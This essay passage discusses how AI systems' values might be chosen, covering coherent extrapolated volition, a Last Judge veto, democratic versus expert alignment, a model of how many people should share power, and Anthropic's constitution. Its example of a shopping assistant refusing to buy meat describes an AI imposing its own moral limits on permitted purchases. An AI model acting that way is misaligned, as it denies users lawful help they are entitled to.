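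He later proposed a safeguard in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The machine would separately predict the improved wishes of everyone who had contributed to the project. These contributors could approve or reject humanity's plan but not edit it. If they rejected it, the machine would try again without those parts of people's improved selves that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. This might prevent a terrible outcome, but it would also give the builders a veto that nobody else had, which is hard to reconcile with treating them like everyone else.

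Combining people's wishes is risky too. One method has them bargain, and if they cannot agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. On the same Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts an objection to this method from Thomas Cederborg. Say that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as paradise is good. Even if the other 99% would all create paradise, the lottery is worth only

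0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to them. They would be better off accepting a bargain worth nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky comments that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not clever enough to build the machine. He also thinks the scheme far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. A method meant to spare its designers from having to be wise therefore still needs very able designers.

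### The Last Judge

Before the machine acts, a person Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge could inspect its plan. The programmers would choose a judge who is tolerant and broad-minded, and the judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky would let the programmers shut the machine off but not edit the outcome, because anyone who edited the outcome would be choosing it.

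Even a good judge might be horrified by a future that is good. Yudkowsky imagines an American from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether to end slavery at all if it led there. But without a judge, nobody would catch an AI that had misunderstood its task. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the design needs a judge.

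A veto also becomes a way of choosing if the judge can use it often enough. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Picking one plan out of three gives a person log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, compared with four bits for picking one out of sixteen. On Arbital he suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers can't learn what was wrong and adjust the next plan to suit themselves.

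Even a judge who only had to answer once would need much of the wisdom that the scheme was meant to avoid relying on. Professional philosophers gave different answers when a question was worded differently, so a judge's approval might depend on how the machine described its plan. The programmers would also have to identify a suitable judge, and they could not find out in time whether they had chosen well.

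### Choosing the method is still choosing

Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". For example, the programmers must decide whose wishes count. He would count everyone alive when the AI starts running, and let them choose whether to include animals or the dead.

One reader commenting on the Arbital page disputes that this is the obvious fair choice. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want votes for future generations. These choices would matter a great deal, because the people born in the next two centuries could easily outvote the living. The machine could not simply predict what those future people would want, because their wants would depend partly on what it did.

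The computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubted that humanity's improved wishes would agree at all. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) points out that a prediction covers many possible futures, and people might want different things in each. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by having the machine shut down safely if it found no agreement, but that would not stop anyone else from building a machine with other aims. Hibbard also thought it a mistake to tell people to ignore politics when Google, IBM and the American military had far more money than Yudkowsky's institute. He was right about the money, and large companies later built the leading systems.

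Hibbard also objected that the theory assumed a final state of human history. This is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky wanted the first version to be able to replace itself with whatever humanity preferred, and hoped it would give people "a breathing space to grow up". Hibbard preferred a machine that kept responding to living people, which would give them more chances to correct it. The machine would combine everyone's happiness using a formula that gave extra weight to unhappiness, but someone would still have to choose that formula.

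The machine may also have nothing definite to predict. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a people's collective will does not exist independently of the procedures for finding it. They discuss deliberative polling, in which organisers bring together a representative sample of the public, give them information, let them argue, and then ask for their views. This is a modest, practical version of asking what people would want if they knew more. The answer still depends on the questions the organisers ask and the options they offer.

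Revel and Pénigaud think AI could help by summarising what large numbers of people write in their own words, but they would treat the summary as a guide, not a binding decision. If they are right, two equally reasonable ways of extrapolating humanity's wishes might produce different results without either being mistaken. The programmers' choice of method would then determine the result, even if they had never seen that result and gave themselves only one vote each.

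### Experts or the public

Without a machine that can predict what a wiser humanity would want, developers have to ask people living today. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of giving a system certain values from the problem of choosing those values. For example, a company that trains a system on people's ratings of its answers still has to decide whether to collect those ratings from moral philosophers or from the public.

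Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer, so nobody can prove that certain values are correct. Such a proof would justify building those values into AI, even over other people's objections. Steingrüber and Baum call the lack of one a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic choice hope to fill the gap with the political justification that everyone the system affects had a say.

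They think the best argument for democratic choice concerns coercion. For example, a developer whose shopping assistant refuses to buy meat is imposing a moral view on its users. To turn this complaint into an argument against experts, a supporter of democratic choice has to show that such refusals can coerce people, that the coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could neither justify nor avoid it.

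Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. A customer who can easily buy the meat herself, or switch to another assistant, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket is vegan. People who disagree about values may also disagree about what makes a vote fair, so the vote meant to provide a justification would itself need to be justified. If people agree on very little, the designers will still have to choose most of the system's values. The jury theorem does not show that the public should decide, because a panel of experts can vote too.

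Experts may also have a way to deal with uncertainty. They could give each moral view a weight according to how likely it is to be true, and have the system choose whatever does best on average, a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Imagine that they think it 70% likely that buying meat is mildly good, worth 1 point, and 30% likely that it is seriously wrong, worth −10. The average is

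0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3,

so the assistant refuses, although the experts think the purchase is probably harmless. If they thought the stricter view only 5% likely, the average would be +0.45 and the assistant would buy the meat. The rule helps people who are unsure to act consistently, but it does not tell them which weights to use, and people who disagree about meat will probably disagree about those as well.

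Steingrüber and Baum cautiously conclude that relying on experts or the public alone may not be enough, and that a hybrid may work best for at least some uses. The public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any that people had missed or veto some. Alternatively, experts could decide some kinds of case and the public others. Steingrüber and Baum leave open which questions should go to whom. They also want safeguards against any one AI becoming unavoidable and against different AIs having values too similar to each other's.

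Their suggestion protects customers better than it protects the long-run course of human development. A customer can change her own assistant, but she cannot change the values of the machines that guard her country. She also cannot choose the AI tutors for other people's children, although she will share a society with those children.

### How many people should share the power

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines wisdom as "the ability to reliably get the most important things at least approximately right". That is a lower standard than finding the single wise course, and great wealth might lower it further. If a state became so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, giving 10% would do them little more good than giving 0.1%. The best argument for a benign dictator in an age of advanced AI may therefore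 be that he would need to be only slightly kind to do almost as much good for the poor as a saint would.

The same argument makes it very important to avoid a ruler with no kindness at all. If 90% of the people who might gain power are at least slightly generous, there is a 10% chance that a single ruler is not generous at all. If ten people with independent characters each control a share of the wealth, the chance that none of them is generous is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a generous future could come about through many actors or through one very powerful and generous one.

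Other good aims could use almost unlimited resources. *The value of moral diversity* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, presents a simple model of such aims, which it credits to MacAskill. The model divides powerful people into three types. "Bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term for those who seek the good of all beings, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing lives. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers" care mainly about life nearer home, so the others can get distant galaxies by giving them little in exchange.

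The model assumes that the bodhisattvas have the correct values, so the value of the future equals the share of distant resources they control. That share is B ÷ (B + R), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. If there are no bodhisattvas and no rivals, the future is worth roughly nothing.

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 a rival, a randomly chosen person has a 0.9998 chance of being neither. Among N powerful people, the chance that all of them are neither is 0.9998ᴺ. Whenever there is at least one bodhisattva or rival, the bodhisattvas control half the resources on average, because the two types are equally common. The expected value of the future is therefore

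0.5 × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ).

Forethought also considers "destroyers", who would wreck everything if they could. If even one of them has power, the future is worth nothing. The last column of the table assumes that one person in a million is a destroyer.

| People sharing power | Expected value | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
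| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

At first, each extra person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Beyond a few tens of thousands, extra people barely raise the expected value, and they make it more likely that someone is a destroyer. Forethought tries a range of rates for destroyers, from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, and finds that the best number of people is about 10,000. It gives this result less weight because it doubts that one person could destroy so much without others preventing it.

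A larger group of powerful people can also more easily fund things that everyone values a little. If a person values a shared good only a thousandth as much as her private projects, she gains from a deal to fund it only if at least 1,000 people join in. Powerful people may also think better when they have equals who disagree with them, because a lone ruler may hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first hundred people. Based on its whole model, it estimates that the best number of powerful people is between 10,000 and a million.

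These figures depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also assumes that powerful people differ as much as two people picked at random from the world, whereas a group that seized power would probably share a background. Ten such people might add little more variety than one, which is another form of Glover's worry about a limited outlook. The model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. Forethought therefore thinks the best number is probably higher than the model's estimate.

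Careful selection would help, and a defender of guardianship could fairly object that nobody proposes to choose a ruler at random. But the expected value of having one ruler is still the probability that he is a bodhisattva. To match 10,000 randomly chosen people, a society would have to be about 43% sure that its ruler was a bodhisattva. That is a lot of confidence to have in a candidate, given that economists cannot identify most of the good national leaders even after decades of growth figures.

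The model also works only if one set of values is correct. If value pluralism is true and no single use of the galaxies is best, the bodhisattvas' share measures how much one party gets rather than how well the future has gone.

### What developers say and who decides

As of late 2026, the companies that build the leading AI systems mostly choose those systems' values themselves. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its choices in *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. One employee wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models.

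Anthropic does not claim to know the one right set of values, and it relies more on being able to correct its mistakes than on being right at the start. It defines good values as real care for others combined with practical wisdom, not "a fixed set of 'correct' values". It expects some of its current thinking to look "perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect" and plans to revise the document. For now, it wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight even above being ethical, because imperfect training could give a model bad values without anyone noticing.

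Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This addresses the first danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, which is that a dictator with obedient machines no longer needs soldiers who might disobey him. A machine that could refuse would partly restore that check.

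But the company that accepts this limit also trains the model, and could train one without it. Anthropic says it already has some specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that the constitution creates no legal liability for the company. Outsiders would find it hard to enforce if Anthropic's leaders changed their minds.

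In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks it is far too early to make the constitution harder to change, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. He is probably right, but a company that can easily correct a mistaken value can just as easily remove a limit on its own power. Requiring an outside body to approve certain changes could reduce this problem without freezing the rest of the document.

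Governments also have some say. Under Chinese rules in force since 2023, AI services that generate text or images for the public must uphold "core socialist values". Developers sometimes consult the public, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an experimental model. Anthropic still decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

Several companies offer competing AI systems, so someone who dislikes one system's values can usually try another. This gives users much of the protection against coercion that Steingrüber and Baum want, at least while the systems remain different and nobody has to use a particular one. But it is mostly senior staff at a few companies in two countries who decide what values those systems will have. They number far fewer than 10,000 and are much more alike than people picked at random from around the world.
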